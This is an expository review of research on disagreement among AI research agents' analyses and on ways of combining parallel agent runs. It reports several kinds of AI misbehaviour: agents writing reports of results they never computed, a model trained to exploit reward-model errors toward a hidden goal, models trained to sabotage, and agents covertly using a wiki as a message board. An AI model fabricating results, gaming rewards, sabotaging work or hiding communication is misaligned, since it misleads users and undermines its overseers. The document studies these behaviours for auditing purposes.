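Reports leave out many of the choices a reader needs to know to understand why two analyses disagree. Balaji and colleagues built ForkSCOPE, a set of programs that uses language models to recover these choices from the analysis code. They applied it to 204 of the soccer analyses by Bertran and colleagues' agents, all run with Claude Sonnet 4.5, and to 19 by the original human teams.

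The programs first split each analysis into individual decisions and merge those that do the same thing under different names. They then group decisions into the same fork if a competent analyst could not make both in a single script. For example, treating skin tone as a continuous scale and splitting it into two groups are alternatives at the same fork. Dropping missing records and adjusting for a player's position belong to different forks because an analyst can do both.

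The 223 analyses contained 3,946 decisions, which came down to 777 options at 317 forks. Most forks appeared in only a few analyses. To find the ones where analysts really divided, the researchers calculated an effective number of options:

effective options = 1 / (s₁² + s₂² + …)

Each s is the share of analyses that took one option, and never reaching the fork counts as an option. An even split between two options gives 2 effective options, while a 90% to 10% split gives 1.2. Only 17 forks had more than 1.5 effective options and appeared in at least a quarter of the analyses.

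The fork most strongly associated with the agents' verdicts was how to calculate the standard errors. Standard errors don't change the estimated difference in red cards, but they determine whether it counts as significant. Many agents may therefore have disagreed less about the size of the effect than about how sure they could be that it was real. When tested on analyses left out of the calculation, the forks explained about 29% of the variance in verdicts but only 8% of the variance in estimated effects (measured as the logarithm of the odds ratio). These are only associations, because agents that made one choice often made others with it.

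Using only the written reports, the researchers recovered about 64% of the decisions in the agents' code and 53% of those in the human teams' code. Between 7% and 9% of decisions appeared in the code without any mention in the text. This range is uncertain because it roughly doubled when a different model read the analyses.

ForkSCOPE involves analytic choices of its own. Rerunning the step that groups options into forks gave between about 281 and 317 forks from identical input. The common forks were stable, however, and all 40 forks reached by more than ten analyses in one complete build appeared again in a second. A list written beforehand can miss common decision points, and the one Bertran and colleagues used had no counterpart for 60% of the most common ones.

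### When the data contain nothing to find

With real data, nobody can say how many of the conflicting conclusions are wrong. Liu (2026) avoided this problem in *Evaluating Large Language Model Research Agents as Tests of Return Predictability* by simulating the data. In each sample, the agent saw 700 months of investment returns and eight series that might help predict them. It could build any forecasting model, then had to judge whether the model would beat a forecast based on the historical average. In 110 of the samples, none of the eight series had any connection to returns.

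In 34% of these empty samples, Claude Opus 5.5 reported that its model would win. GPT-6.1 Sol did so in 16% and GPT-6.1 Terra in 44%. A conventional statistical test that corrected for the number of predictors gave a false positive in 8%. Without such a correction, if eight useless predictors each have a 5% chance of looking significant, at least one will do so about 34% of the time (1 − 0.95⁸).

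Liu ran 20 of the empty samples three times with each agent. All three verdicts agreed in 80% of the samples for Opus, 85% for Sol and 70% for Terra. Agreement was similar when the data contained a weak real signal (85%, 70% and 70%). Averaged over both conditions, two runs of the same agent on the same data reached different verdicts 12% to 20% of the time, depending on the agent. A weaker model, Qwen3-32B, gave the same verdict all three times in only 45% of the empty samples.

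Agreement of 80% between an agent's runs is limited evidence that the agent is trustworthy, because much of that agreement came from the runs sharing the same data. If each Opus run had an independent 34% chance of a false positive, three runs would all agree only about 33% of the time (0.34³ + 0.66³). The corresponding figures are 60% for Sol and 26% for Terra. Actual agreement was much higher, most likely because a chance pattern strong enough to mislead one run often misleads the next. The comparison is rough, because the false-positive rates come from all 110 samples and the agreement rates from only 20. But it shows why repeating an analysis of one dataset gives little protection against chance patterns in that dataset.

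The framing of the question changed more verdicts than rerunning did. In a separate set of simulated samples, Liu added a sentence to the instructions saying either that earlier research pointed to a real signal or that prediction was very unlikely to work. Opus reported success in 61% of samples with the optimistic sentence and 32% with the skeptical one. The rates were 59% and 19% for Sol, and 87% and 34% for Terra. At least 29% of Opus's verdicts therefore changed with the sentence, compared with 12% between ordinary repeats.

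The agents became much more careful when another sentence told them to report success only if they would reject the hypothesis of no predictability at the 5% level, after allowing for every specification they had tried. False positives fell to 3% for Opus, none for Sol and 1% for Terra. But when a weak predictor existed, detection rates also fell, from 74% to 45% for Opus, from 59% to 6% for Sol and from 71% to 15% for Terra. A conventional test with a 1% false positive rate would have detected the predictor about 25% of the time, so Sol and Terra were more cautious than necessary.

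Some of the disagreement in Liu's original experiment therefore came from agents using different standards of proof, because the instructions had not set one. When the instructions stated a standard, the agents' conclusions were more alike and usually right about the empty samples, even though the agents had been told nothing new about the data.

### Error or honest uncertainty

The spread of conclusions can be read as a fault in the agents, on the view that each question has a right answer that a better agent would find more consistently. Every report of success in Liu's empty samples was a false positive, which supports this reading. So does a test in which Miao and colleagues shuffled the immigration figures among countries and years to break any link with attitudes to welfare. Agents with opposing personas still reached opposing conclusions, so their choices could evidently produce a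 difference even without a link in the data. The gap was 0.008, or 40% of the gap in the real data.

The other reading is that the spread reveals uncertainty that a single analysis hides. If several methods are equally defensible and give different answers, a report that uses only one of them sounds more certain than it should. Miao and colleagues express this by splitting the variance of an estimate into two parts:

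variance of an estimate = average variance from sampling + variance between analyses

An ordinary standard error covers only sampling error, not the variation that comes from the choice of method. On the immigration question, the variation from method was larger. The researchers collected 4,392 specifications that had passed review, from agents with opposing beliefs and from neutral ones. The middle 95% of the estimates covered a range 2.8 times as wide as the average specification's own 95% confidence interval. About 71% of the estimates were negative and most of the rest were positive, so the data lean negative but the sign depends on the method.

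They also propose a number, the m-value, for how unusual a reported result is among the analyses that someone could have run. If T is the result of a randomly chosen specification and t is the reported result, then:

m = 2 × the smaller of P(T ≤ t) and P(T ≥ t)

If 1.5% of the specifications give a result at least as negative as the reported one, the m-value is 0.03. Of the results that the human teams had reported on the same question, 13.5% had an m-value below 0.05. Random draws from the agents' specifications would give 5%. Miao and colleagues see the excess as a sign of selective reporting.

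There are other possible explanations. About 20% of the human results used types of statistical model that the agents never tried, and a specialist may have good reasons for an unusual method. The m-value can show that a result is unusual but not that it is wrong. It also depends on which analyses make up the comparison, and two of the three groups of agents had been given a belief to start from. Rebuilding the collection with a different AI model left 93% of the human results on the same side of the 0.05 line, but both models could share a blind spot.

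The main weakness of treating the spread as a measure of uncertainty is that it depends on which agents are chosen. On the same market data, the Claude agents' estimates of trading volume had a range six times as wide as the Codex agents'. A wide spread does show that the conclusion depends on choices somebody has to defend, but a narrow one may only show that the agents tend to make the same choices.

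The source of the spread in agents' conclusions matters more than its width. If the agents used two meanings of "trading volume", the person asking can say which one they want. If the agents are seeing patterns in noise, they need a stricter standard of proof or new data. If they used different defensible methods to estimate the same thing, the spread reflects real uncertainty, and rerunning an agent until it settles on one answer would hide that uncertainty.

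Fixing more of the analysis in advance can help show why agents disagree. Bertran and colleagues gave their agents the documented method of one human team that had analysed the soccer data, and let them depart from it where they saw good reason. The agents' estimates clustered around the team's figure, so the details that the team hadn't written down made little difference.

Gao and Xiao did something similar for ten published papers. One agent listed the possible choices, a second screened them for validity, and a third ran the remaining combinations. For one paper, all 216 specifications gave an effect with the same sign as the published one, although the typical effect was about half the published size. For another, 78% of the 108 informative specifications gave the opposite sign to the published result. Some conclusions evidently hold under nearly every reasonable choice, but a single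 analysis can't show which ones.

### Whether an auditor can settle the matter

An auditor that checks each run can remove plain mistakes. In pilot runs, some of Bertran and colleagues' agents had written confident reports of results they never computed, and others had recalled the published soccer findings instead of analyzing the data. Their auditor compared each report with the transcript and rejected 53% and 57% of runs from the two personas told to seek confirmation, compared with 21% to 23% from the other three. Rejecting these runs narrowed the gap between personas but didn't close it. The auditor also missed some of the rare cases in which an agent reported that a hypothesis was supported even though its estimate pointed the other way, and the researchers corrected those with a simple rule.

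Two sound analyses can contradict each other, and an auditor that checks only whether each one is acceptable will pass both. In the experiment by Miao and colleagues, an AI reviewer passed 137 of the 160 final analyses, and pass rates did not differ significantly between opposing personas. At least two of three human reviewers with doctoral-level training in statistics passed 31 of a sample of 40. The reviewers saw a summary like one in a published paper, without the other 99 specifications the agent had tried.

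The AI reviewer's verdict on whether an analysis was sound matched the human majority on only 28 of the 40 analyses, or 70%. That is about the rate expected by chance if the AI passed 86% of analyses, its overall rate, and the humans passed 78% (0.86 × 0.78 + 0.14 × 0.22). The AI's pass rate on those 40 may have differed a little from its overall rate, and Miao and colleagues report moderate agreement on a statistic designed for cases where most items pass. Still, the 70% match is weak evidence that the AI and the experts rejected the same analyses.

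Having agents revise their work after a review didn't bring their results closer together either. Gao and Xiao had two AI reviewers comment on each of the 150 market reports. Afterwards, 42% of the agents changed at least one measure, but the interquartile range changed by less than 11% on every question, and agents were no more likely to move toward the median than away from it.

The researchers then showed the agents the five reports with the highest ratings. Among agents that settled on the same type of measure, the spread fell by 80% to 99%, but mostly because the agents imitated those reports. On trading volume, 87% of the agents that had counted dollars switched to shares, and 68% of those that had counted shares switched to dollars. In the human finance study, several rounds of feedback and revision cut the interquartile range by 47%, according to Donovan. The human researchers also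 read the best reports during those rounds, so some of their convergence may have been imitation too.

An auditor also has to make choices. When Gao and Xiao had a model from another company repeat their assessment of the ten papers, the two models agreed on 66% of the options both considered and on the overall verdict for six papers. For one of the other four, the first model required a significance test based on redrawing the study's random assignment, and none of the 180 specifications passed. The second model chose a different test, and 38% of its specifications passed. *An AI-Powered Multiverse Analysis of Empirical Finance Research* (2026) used one auditor, analyzed each paper once, and acknowledges that different agents might have produced different ratings and results.

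An auditor that sees only one run cannot tell how many others there were. Bertran and colleagues' auditor could spot an agent that searched through specifications for a favorable result, because the transcript showed the search. A user can get the same effect by starting many honest runs and keeping the one they like, and none of the transcripts will show the selection. In the immigration data, 71% of the approved specifications gave a negative estimate, so ten drawn at random would include at least one that was not negative about 97% of the time (1 − 0.71¹⁰). A whole run of 100 specifications cost about $1.68. To detect this kind of selection, the auditor would need a record of every run the user started.

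## Combining several runs into one answer

Reporting only the most convenient of many runs hides how much they disagree. But combining the same runs honestly can give a better answer than a single run usually does. This can be done by counting how many runs gave each answer, selecting one run, merging the findings of all the runs, or letting the agents share findings while they work.

### Majority vote

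To take a vote, someone runs the agent several times, groups the final answers that mean the same thing, and picks the answer with the largest group. This requires no knowledge of the subject and almost no work beyond the runs. But the answers have to be short enough to match, such as a name or a number, so a vote can't combine two long reports.

A vote favors the agent's most common answer, whether or not it is right. Suppose an agent is right in 40% of its runs. The right answer still wins if the other runs each give a different wrong answer, but it usually loses if they all give the same wrong answer, and adding runs makes that loss more likely.

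The outage is a case of the second kind, because 41% of runs correctly blame the network and 53.1% blame the deployment. In a vote among five runs, the network fault wins outright about 33% of the time, so the vote does worse than a single run. In a vote among 100 runs, the network fault wins only about 10% of the time.

Voting has had mixed results on real tasks. Zhang, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Argus*, tested votes among eight runs on BrowseComp, a benchmark of hard-to-find facts. Voting raised one agent's accuracy from 55.0% to 56.2% but lowered the accuracy of two stronger agents, from 64.0% to 60.0% and from 70.2% to 67.0%. Lee, Yen and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Aggregation for Parallel Scaling of Long-Horizon Agentic Tasks*, found gains of 5 to 11 points for three other agents on 150 questions from the same benchmark. Whether voting helps seems to depend on how much an agent's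 wrong answers vary between runs, which its average accuracy does not measure.

### Choosing one run with a checker

Best-of-N selection starts N runs, scores each result and keeps the one with the highest score. With a perfect checker, it succeeds whenever at least one run does, so its success rate is pass@N. For five runs on the outage, that is 93%. The shop's engineers have a fairly good check, which is to restore the previous version of the software. If the shop stays down, the new version is probably not the cause.

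An imperfect checker limits what extra runs can add. Suppose it accepts 90% of the reports that blame the network and 20% of those that blame the deployment, and the engineers pick an accepted report at random. However many runs they start, the report they pick will be right only about 78% of the time:

0.41 × 0.9 / (0.41 × 0.9 + 0.531 × 0.2) = 0.78

A checker may also make the same mistake about the same claim every time. If it accepts every report that blames the deployment, because the timing makes that cause plausible, the figure falls to 41%, no better than a single run.

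For many research questions there is nothing to check an answer against, so developers use substitutes such as the agent's stated confidence. When Lee and colleagues kept the most confident of eight runs, GLM-4.7-Flash's accuracy on BrowseComp rose from 27% to 51%. On difficult medical questions that need long answers, its score rose only slightly, from 8.7 to 9.9. Stated confidence is useful where it tends to reflect whether the agent has found the answer. It would not help with the outage, where the agent confidently blames the deployment.

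### Reading the reports or searching the trajectories

An aggregator is a language model that receives the output of several runs and writes a new answer. The simplest version reads only the final reports. If one report quotes a network record that is missing from the others, the aggregator might give that record more weight than the number of reports that disagree.

However, final reports leave out a lot, such as the contrary results that agents ignored in the study by Gogleva and colleagues. An aggregator can find these omissions only by reading the trajectories. But each trajectory can be hundreds of thousands of tokens long, so eight of them won't fit in one prompt. A developer can have a model summarize each trajectory first, but this is expensive, and the summary may leave out a crucial line.

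Lee and colleagues built AggAgent, an aggregator that searches the trajectories the way an agent searches a set of files. It starts with the question and some basic facts about each run, such as its length and which tools the agent used. It then retrieves the final answers and looks for disagreements. To check a disputed claim, it searches a trajectory for keywords and reads the steps around a match, including what the tools returned. Finally, it writes its own answer, which may combine parts of several runs. It cannot access the web, so it can only use what the runs collected.

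The test covered six benchmarks. Three require a single answer: BrowseComp, a version of it with a fixed document collection, and Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level academic questions. One requires a complete set of answers, and two require long reports, which are graded against lists of criteria. Each of three models attempted every question eight times and then acted as the aggregator for its own attempts. The table gives average scores over the six benchmarks. Voting is impossible on the last three, so the averages for the two kinds of vote use the single-run score there.

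| How the eight runs were combined | GLM-4.7-Flash | Qwen3.5-122B | MiniMax-M2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not combined (one run) | 30.0 | 40.2 | 44.0 |
| Majority vote | 32.8 | 43.4 | 47.8 |
| Vote weighted by stated confidence | 37.6 | 46.2 | 50.6 |
| Run with the fewest tool calls | 34.7 | 45.8 | 48.0 |
| Most confident run | 39.0 | 49.8 | 52.8 |
| Aggregator reads summaries of the trajectories | 41.2 | 51.7 | 53.9 |
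| Aggregator reads final answers | 42.6 | 52.8 | 54.9 |
| AggAgent searches the trajectories | 47.9 | 55.8 | 57.3 |

AggAgent scored 2.4 to 5.3 points higher than an aggregator that read only the final answers. It added 5.7% to the cost of the eight runs, compared with 3.7% for reading the final answers and 41% for writing and reading summaries.

Searching the trajectories helped most with long reports. GLM's score on medical questions rose from 15.7 with final answers to 28.0 with AggAgent. On BrowseComp, the gain over reading final answers was only four of the 150 questions for GLM, two for Qwen and one for MiniMax. When runs give short answers to a factual question, those answers apparently contain most of what an aggregator needs.

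AggAgent also did better when it wrote a new answer than when it had to adopt one run's answer unchanged, again mainly on long reports. Different runs cover different parts of a broad question well, so no single report is best throughout. Hiding the agent's written reasoning lowered the average score by 2.8 points for GLM and by almost nothing for MiniMax, so the benefit came mostly from what the tools had returned.

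### Pooling the evidence about the outage

Pooling evidence requires only one run to have found the decisive record, and at least one of five runs on the outage does so 93% of the time (1 − 0.59⁵). Pooling can therefore do as well as a perfect checker, while a vote among the same five runs is right only about a third of the time. This assumes that the aggregator always recognizes the record. Otherwise, the success rate is about 0.93 times the share of cases in which it does. The aggregator has to recognize the record at least 44% of the time for pooling to beat a single run, which is right 41% of the time.

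That is not guaranteed. If an aggregator did no better than the models Gogleva and colleagues tested on a shared record (52% on average), the outage figure would fall to about 48%.

AggAgent's results also show that right answers are easier to recognize for some kinds of question than for others. On BrowseComp, at least one of GLM's eight runs was right on 59% of questions and AggAgent was right on 56%, so it nearly always picked out a right answer when there was one. On Humanity's Last Exam, the figures were 51% and 37%. BrowseComp answers are hard to find but usually easy to confirm, whereas judging an answer to an expert-level question may take as much knowledge as producing it.

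A stronger model can act as the aggregator. When MiniMax combined GLM's runs on the version of BrowseComp with fixed documents, it answered more questions correctly than the eight runs had between them, so some of its right answers must have come from combining runs that were each wrong.

### Anthropic's investigator agent

In July 2025, Anthropic described an agent that investigates other language models. It can chat with the model it is investigating, search that model's training data, and use interpretability tools to see which concepts are active inside the model. The agent's main weakness was sticking to its first ideas, and it did much better when its developers combined many runs.

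The test was a game from Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), first played by teams of human researchers. Anthropic had trained a model on descriptions of errors in reward models, the programs that score a model's answers during training, and then trained it to exploit some of those errors. The model then did whatever it believed reward models would score highly, including things its training had never rewarded, such as adding chocolate to recipes. To win, the investigator had to discover both the odd habits and the goal behind them.

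A single run succeeded 13% of the time under realistic conditions. The agent tended to fixate on an early hypothesis, so Anthropic ran many agents in parallel and added an outer loop, in which another agent collected their findings and continued the investigation. This raised the success rate to 42%. According to Boyer's (2025) reading-group notes on the work, *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, each run took three to eight hours, and the outer agent started with ten randomly chosen reports.

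If the ten reports came from independent runs that each had a 13% chance of winning, at least one of them would contain the answer about 75% of the time (1 − 0.87¹⁰). The outer loop reached 42%, roughly what a perfect judge would achieve with four runs. The outer agent probably overlooked or rejected the right answer sometimes. Some of its successes may also have come from combining partial findings, in which case it missed the right answer even more often.

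Anthropic cautions that the agent's success rate may be lower elsewhere, because the researchers developed it on the same game they used to test it. They also planted the goal deliberately, and a model's real faults may be harder or easier to find than a planted one. Anthropic adds that the agent sometimes failed in ways a person would not, such as losing track of a long investigation. Boyer notes that on commercial models the agent found harmful content but missed subtler behavior, such as blackmail.

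Later projects have tested such agents on a wider range of cases. Sheshadri and colleagues trained 56 models with 14 kinds of hidden behavior, so an agent can no longer do well by being suited to just one game. In January 2026, Anthropic had a human auditor and an auditing agent examine five models, three of which it had trained to sabotage its work. They identified all three and cleared the other two, though the three models did not try to hide their sabotage. Google DeepMind's *Gram* (2026) tests Gemini models in 17 simulated jobs that give them a reason to commit sabotage, and includes an experimental investigator agent.

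*How good are slop vestigators* had agents investigate a harder case, a real incident in which researchers discovered a group of AI agents using an obscure German wiki as a message board. It compared the investigators' reports with a list of findings. The best models covered up to 51% of the list and did better with more time.

### Sending agents back for missing evidence

AggAgent can't help if every run missed the decisive record, which happens 7% of the time with five runs on the outage. Zhang and colleagues' system, Argus, can start new searches after the first results come in. One agent, the Navigator, gives several Searchers differently worded versions of the question. Each Searcher works alone and returns its whole trajectory.

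The Navigator turns these trajectories into a graph of evidence and claims. Each piece of evidence includes the address of its source, and links show which claims it supports or contradicts. If five Searchers read the same page, it enters the graph once, so a claim doesn't look better supported just because many runs found the same source. The Navigator then looks for claims with too little support, contradictions between sources, and parts of the question that no claim addresses. It sends new Searchers to address each one and repeats the process until it judges the graph complete or runs out of budget. It then writes the answer using only the question and the graph.

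| Searcher on BrowseComp | One run | Vote of eight | Aggregator reads eight runs | Argus, one initial Searcher | Argus, eight initial Searchers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Searcher-35B | 55.0% | 56.2% | 56.5% | 62.2% | 74.5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 64.0% | 60.0% | 69.0% | 68.0% | 78.5% |
| Seed 2.0 Pro | 70.2% | 67.0% | 73.8% | 78.6% | 82.4% |

With only one initial Searcher, Argus did better than a vote among eight runs for all three. This suggests that checking a first answer and looking for what it lacks often helps more than rerunning the search seven times.

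The comparison with eight initial Searchers slightly favors Argus, because Argus also sends out follow-up searches that the vote and the plain aggregator don't get. In a separate test, the Navigator scored 74.5% with the full graph and 69.3% with the same evidence and claims as plain text, without any links. The graph therefore explains only about 5 points of the 18-point lead over the plain aggregator. The rest probably came from the extra searches and the Navigator's training.

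For the outage, the Navigator might notice that every report concerns the deployment and send an agent to find out what else changed at the time. But if all the reports present the deployment as the only possible cause, the Navigator may consider the claim well supported and not notice that other causes haven't been investigated.

### Small teams and large ones

Agents can also share findings while they work. In Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), 45 agents looked for security flaws in 15 software projects and discussed them on a shared forum. This swarm found 266 flaws using 27 million tokens. Independent agents, each assigned to a particular part of the code, found 21 using 6.5 million. About half of the flaws the swarm found were outside the folders where the independent agents had been told to look, and within those folders the two methods used about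 the same number of tokens per flaw. The swarm missed nine of the 21 flaws that the independent agents found, so separate runs were still useful.

*Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared the same number of agents working alone, in many small teams, and in one large team. Agents in a team had no manager and posted their findings on a shared forum. In each case, a program scored every attempt and kept the best. The 12 tasks included writing faster code for graphics chips, formalizing a mathematical proof and exploiting a flaw in a browser. Each agent worked for 12 hours.

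With 100 agents based on Qwen3.8-27B, the best of ten teams of ten beat the best of 100 lone agents on 10 of the 12 tasks, and scored 27% higher on average. On the proof task, the best team scored 54.8 out of 100 and the best lone agent scored 19.0. The ten small teams also beat a single team of 100 on all four tasks where the two were compared, by 8% to 30%. Scores on these four tasks fell when the single team grew from 64 agents to 100.

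A statistical model explains the result. If the scores of independent attempts follow a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the expected best of N attempts is:

expected best = μ + σ × a(N)

Here a(N) is the expected maximum of N draws from a standard normal distribution. It is 0 for one attempt, 1.54 for ten and 2.51 for 100, so it grows more and more slowly. A team counts as one attempt, so 100 agents provide 100 attempts if they work alone, ten if they work in teams of ten, and one if they all work as a single team.

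On a task that involved classifying the points of a network, lone agents averaged 52.1 with a standard deviation of 11.8, and teams of ten averaged 79.0 with a standard deviation of 8.5. The model predicts:

100 lone agents: 52.1 + 2.51 × 11.8 = 81.7

ten teams of ten: 79.0 + 1.54 × 8.5 = 92.1

The teams lose some of the benefit of many attempts but gain far more from their higher average. The predicted advantage was 12.7%, and the measured advantage was 17.0%. A single team of 100 gets no benefit from repeated attempts, so it would need an average above 92.1 to win.

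The model correctly predicted the winning method on 9 of the 12 tasks. Its predictions were poor where scores were far from normally distributed. On one task, for instance, a few failed runs with very low scores increased the standard deviation, so the model predicted much higher scores for lone agents than they achieved.

The data for teams are also limited. There were only ten or eleven teams of ten for each task, so each "best of ten teams" result is close to a single observation. There were only one to five teams of each larger size. The forum's index also left out older posts in the teams of 64 and 100, which may have contributed to their poor results.

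Selecting the best team also depends on the scoring program, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge. Faster code is easy to recognize, but ten teams investigating the outage would produce ten reports and no scores. The experiment shows that collaboration can improve an attempt and that a large group can waste agents, but it doesn't help a reader decide which of several conflicting reports to believe.

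### Whether agents should share early

Agents in these teams often copied each other. In one run, six of eight teammates resubmitted a colleague's new best solution within ten minutes. When agents named a teammate, they agreed with that teammate more than three times as often as they disagreed. This copying spreads wrong leads as quickly as good solutions.

*The Epistemic Benefit of Transient Diversity* (Zollman, 2010) shows how sharing results can mislead a group even when all its members respond sensibly to the evidence. In the model, each scientist repeatedly uses whichever of two methods looks better so far, and learns from their own results and those of connected colleagues. The better method may do badly at first by chance. If everyone sees those results, everyone may abandon the method, and then nobody produces the results that would correct the mistake. When scientists have fewer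 connections, some keep using the better method long enough to discover its advantage.

Zollman found that sparsely connected groups settled on the better method more often, although they took longer. Strong initial beliefs had a similar effect, but combining the two could be harmful because the group then stayed divided for too long. The diversity of opinion has to be temporary, since a group gains nothing from evidence it never acts on. Zollman gives the example of stomach ulcers. After a large study in 1954 found no bacteria in the stomach, most researchers dropped the idea that bacteria cause ulcers until the 1980s.

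The argument against keeping agents separate is that they repeat each other's work. Zhang and colleagues make this argument for Argus, because parallel runs often retrieve the same evidence, and extra copies of a page give the aggregator no new information. An agent that knows what the others have read can look elsewhere.

Both arguments apply to the outage. With five separate runs, the chance that at least one finds the decisive record is 93%. Suppose instead that the first agent posts its lead at once and the other four open the same log. All five then start with the deployment log 70% of the time, and the chance falls to 77%:

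0.7 × (1 − 0.8⁵) + 0.3 × (1 − 0.1⁵) = 0.77

If the agents use the forum to divide the work, so that one starts with the network log and four with the deployment log, the chance rises to 96% (1 − 0.1 × 0.8⁴). Sharing which files they have opened helps the agents cover more of the evidence, but sharing their suspicions can lead them all to the same part of it. So it seems sensible for agents to divide the sources early and exchange conclusions only after each has investigated alone.

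Discussion among agents is a poor way to pool evidence. Anthropic gave groups of four agents a choice between two options, such as two candidates for a job. The facts that all four knew favored the wrong option, and each fact that pointed to the right one was known to only one agent. After discussion, groups based on most models voted for the right option only 17% to 36% of the time, while groups based on the strongest model, Mythos 5, did so about 85% of the time. A single agent that received all the facts was nearly always right, whichever model it used. The agents in groups either didn't mention what only they knew or gave way once the others agreed. Giving one aggregator everything the runs found avoids this problem.

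A manager can also coordinate agents, but it can become a bottleneck. When Wang and colleagues replaced the forum with an agent that assigned the work, workers had to wait for instructions and learned nothing directly from each other. On one task, the best of ten managed teams scored 68.4, while teams with a forum averaged 76.5. Argus also has a central agent but does well, perhaps because a search for facts divides more easily into separate jobs.

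### Different starting points and different models

Running the same agent many times produces less variety than the number of runs suggests. When Anthropic asked 30 agents to build a game together, 18 gave their first version of the code the same name. Unless told to start elsewhere, most agents investigating the outage will open the deployment log first.

A developer can instead assign different starting points. Wen, Qiu and colleagues tested this in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* with nine agents based on Claude Opus 4.6. The agents had to find ways to train a strong model using only the judgments of a weaker one. The score was 0 if the strong model ended up no better than the weaker one, and 1 if it did as well as it would if trained on correct labels. Two human researchers had reached 0.23 after seven days.

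Each agent on one team of nine received a different, deliberately vague direction, such as trying interpretability tools or giving some training examples more weight. The other team received no directions. Agents on both teams could share findings on a forum. The researchers sorted the agents' ideas into eleven families of methods to track their variety. The agents without directions soon concentrated on a few families, such as having the strong model learn from its own predictions, while those with directions kept exploring a wider range and improved faster.

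The team with directions reached 0.97. The other team still reached almost three times the human score, according to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026). With one team in each condition, some of the difference could be luck. Prescribing a fixed order of work made the agents perform worse, so it seems better to vary where agents begin than to dictate how they proceed.

Starting runs from different points doesn't remove errors that come from the model itself. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that errors in AI agents' research are more correlated than those in human research, because the agents share weights, training methods and data. In the wiki investigation, *How good are slop vestigators* found OpenAI models less likely than other models to suggest that the agents came from inside an AI company, even when the researchers altered the evidence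 to point to Anthropic instead. Ten runs of one OpenAI model might all have missed that possibility, while another company's model could have raised it.

The drawback of using several models is that some will be weaker, and in a vote their mistakes count as much as a stronger model's right answers. A weaker model can still be useful if someone pools the evidence, because it may open a file that the stronger one tends to skip.

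### How many independent runs ten runs are worth

Correlated errors reduce the value of extra runs, and a standard formula gives the size of the loss. Let r be the correlation between the errors of two runs, measured over many questions with known answers. It is 0 if one run's error says nothing about another's, and 1 if the runs are always right or wrong together. If every pair of n runs has the same correlation, and each result has variance σ², the variance of their average is:

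σ² × (1 + (n − 1)r) / n

An average of m independent runs would have variance σ²/m. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of runs:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

Ten runs with r = 0.3 count as 10/3.7, or about 2.7, independent runs. A hundred count as about 3.3, and adding more runs can never raise the count above 1/r. For repeated runs of one agent, r is the intraclass correlation discussed earlier. The calculated value for DeepSWE-preview is about 0.5, so ten of its runs count as about 1.8.

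The formula applies to averages, and only roughly to votes. Pooling the evidence from all the runs can do better, because only one run needs to find the decisive record. In the case where all five agents open the same log, the first choice accounts for about 43% of the variance (r is about 0.43), so for an average the five runs count as about 1.9 independent runs. But they have a 77% chance of finding the decisive record, the same as 2.8 independent runs would have.

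Mixing models raises the effective number of runs if their errors differ. Suppose two runs of the same model have a correlation of 0.3, and runs of two different models have a correlation of 0.1. With five runs of each model, the average correlation between pairs is 0.19, and the ten runs count as 3.7 independent runs, compared with 2.7 if all ten came from one model. More runs of one model could not raise its effective number to 3.7, because the limit at a correlation of 0.3 is 3.3.

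## How much to believe a conclusion, given the route to it

Runs of one agent tend to share their errors, so ten of them can count as fewer than three independent runs. But an investigator who reasons correctly can choose each step in light of the previous ones without introducing any error, so the fact that an agent chose its evidence as it went along is not in itself a reason to distrust its conclusion. The problems come from errors in how agents reason and in how people interpret their reports.

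### An investigator who reasons correctly

Suppose an investigator compares two explanations of the outage, a faulty deployment (D) and a network fault (N). The likelihood of an explanation is the probability of seeing everything the investigator saw if that explanation is true. The likelihood ratio is the likelihood of D divided by the likelihood of N. Multiplying the odds of D against N before the investigation by this ratio gives the odds after it.

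At each step t, the investigator makes a choice aₜ, such as which log to open, and gets a result oₜ. Both depend on the history so far, hₜ. The likelihood of D is then:

P(record | D) = product over all steps of P(aₜ | hₜ) × P(oₜ | hₜ, aₜ, D)

The likelihood of N has the same form. The term P(aₜ | hₜ) is identical in both, because the investigator chooses on the basis of the history and doesn't know which explanation is true. It therefore cancels:

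likelihood ratio = product over all steps of P(oₜ | hₜ, aₜ, D) / P(oₜ | hₜ, aₜ, N)

Only the results are left in the comparison between explanations. How likely the investigator was to open the deployment log first makes no difference. The decision to stop also cancels, because it is a choice like any other. This is an example of what statisticians call the likelihood principle, under which the likelihoods contain all the evidence that the data provide about the competing explanations.

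The investigator has to judge each result in light of the query that produced it. A search for "deployment error" will return deployment errors whatever caused the outage, so finding some is weak evidence that a deployment caused it.

*Inference and Missing Data* (Rubin, 1976) works out when a statistician can ignore the process that leaves some data unseen. For reasoning based on likelihoods, two conditions are enough. First, the data must be "missing at random", which means that the chance of missing something can depend on what the statistician has seen, but not on the contents of what they haven't. Second, whatever governs the selection must be separate from the quantity they want to estimate. An agent that chooses its next file based only on what it has read so far meets the first condition. *What Is Meant by "Missing at Random"?* (Seaman, Galati and colleagues, 2013) points out that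 statisticians have used the term inconsistently.

Handcock and Gile (2010), in *Modeling social networks from sampled data*, tested the idea on a law firm with 36 partners, where they already knew who worked with whom. They imagined a researcher who starts with two partners, finds their collaborators, and then finds those collaborators' own collaborators. They tried all 630 possible starting pairs except one pair who worked with nobody. On average, the estimates came within 1% of those from the complete network, but samples of the same size differed in how informative they were, depending on the starting pair.

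An unlucky route should therefore leave an ideal investigator more uncertain, not falsely confident. If they have opened only the deployment log, they know that the network log could still change the answer. Chance can still mislead them, but if one of two explanations is true, the probability that the likelihood ratio ever reaches 20 to 1 in favor of the false one is at most 1 in 20, no matter when they stop searching.

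Looking first where one already expects to find the answer may even be rational. *The adaptive nature of confirmation bias* (Brody, Friston and colleagues, 2026) models someone who updates correctly and wants to minimize the chance of picking the wrong hypothesis. In the model, the best source of evidence leans toward the hypothesis that the person already favors. The model uses mathematics from quantum theory and covers sources that have no joint probability distribution, so it is only loosely relevant to a choice between two log files.

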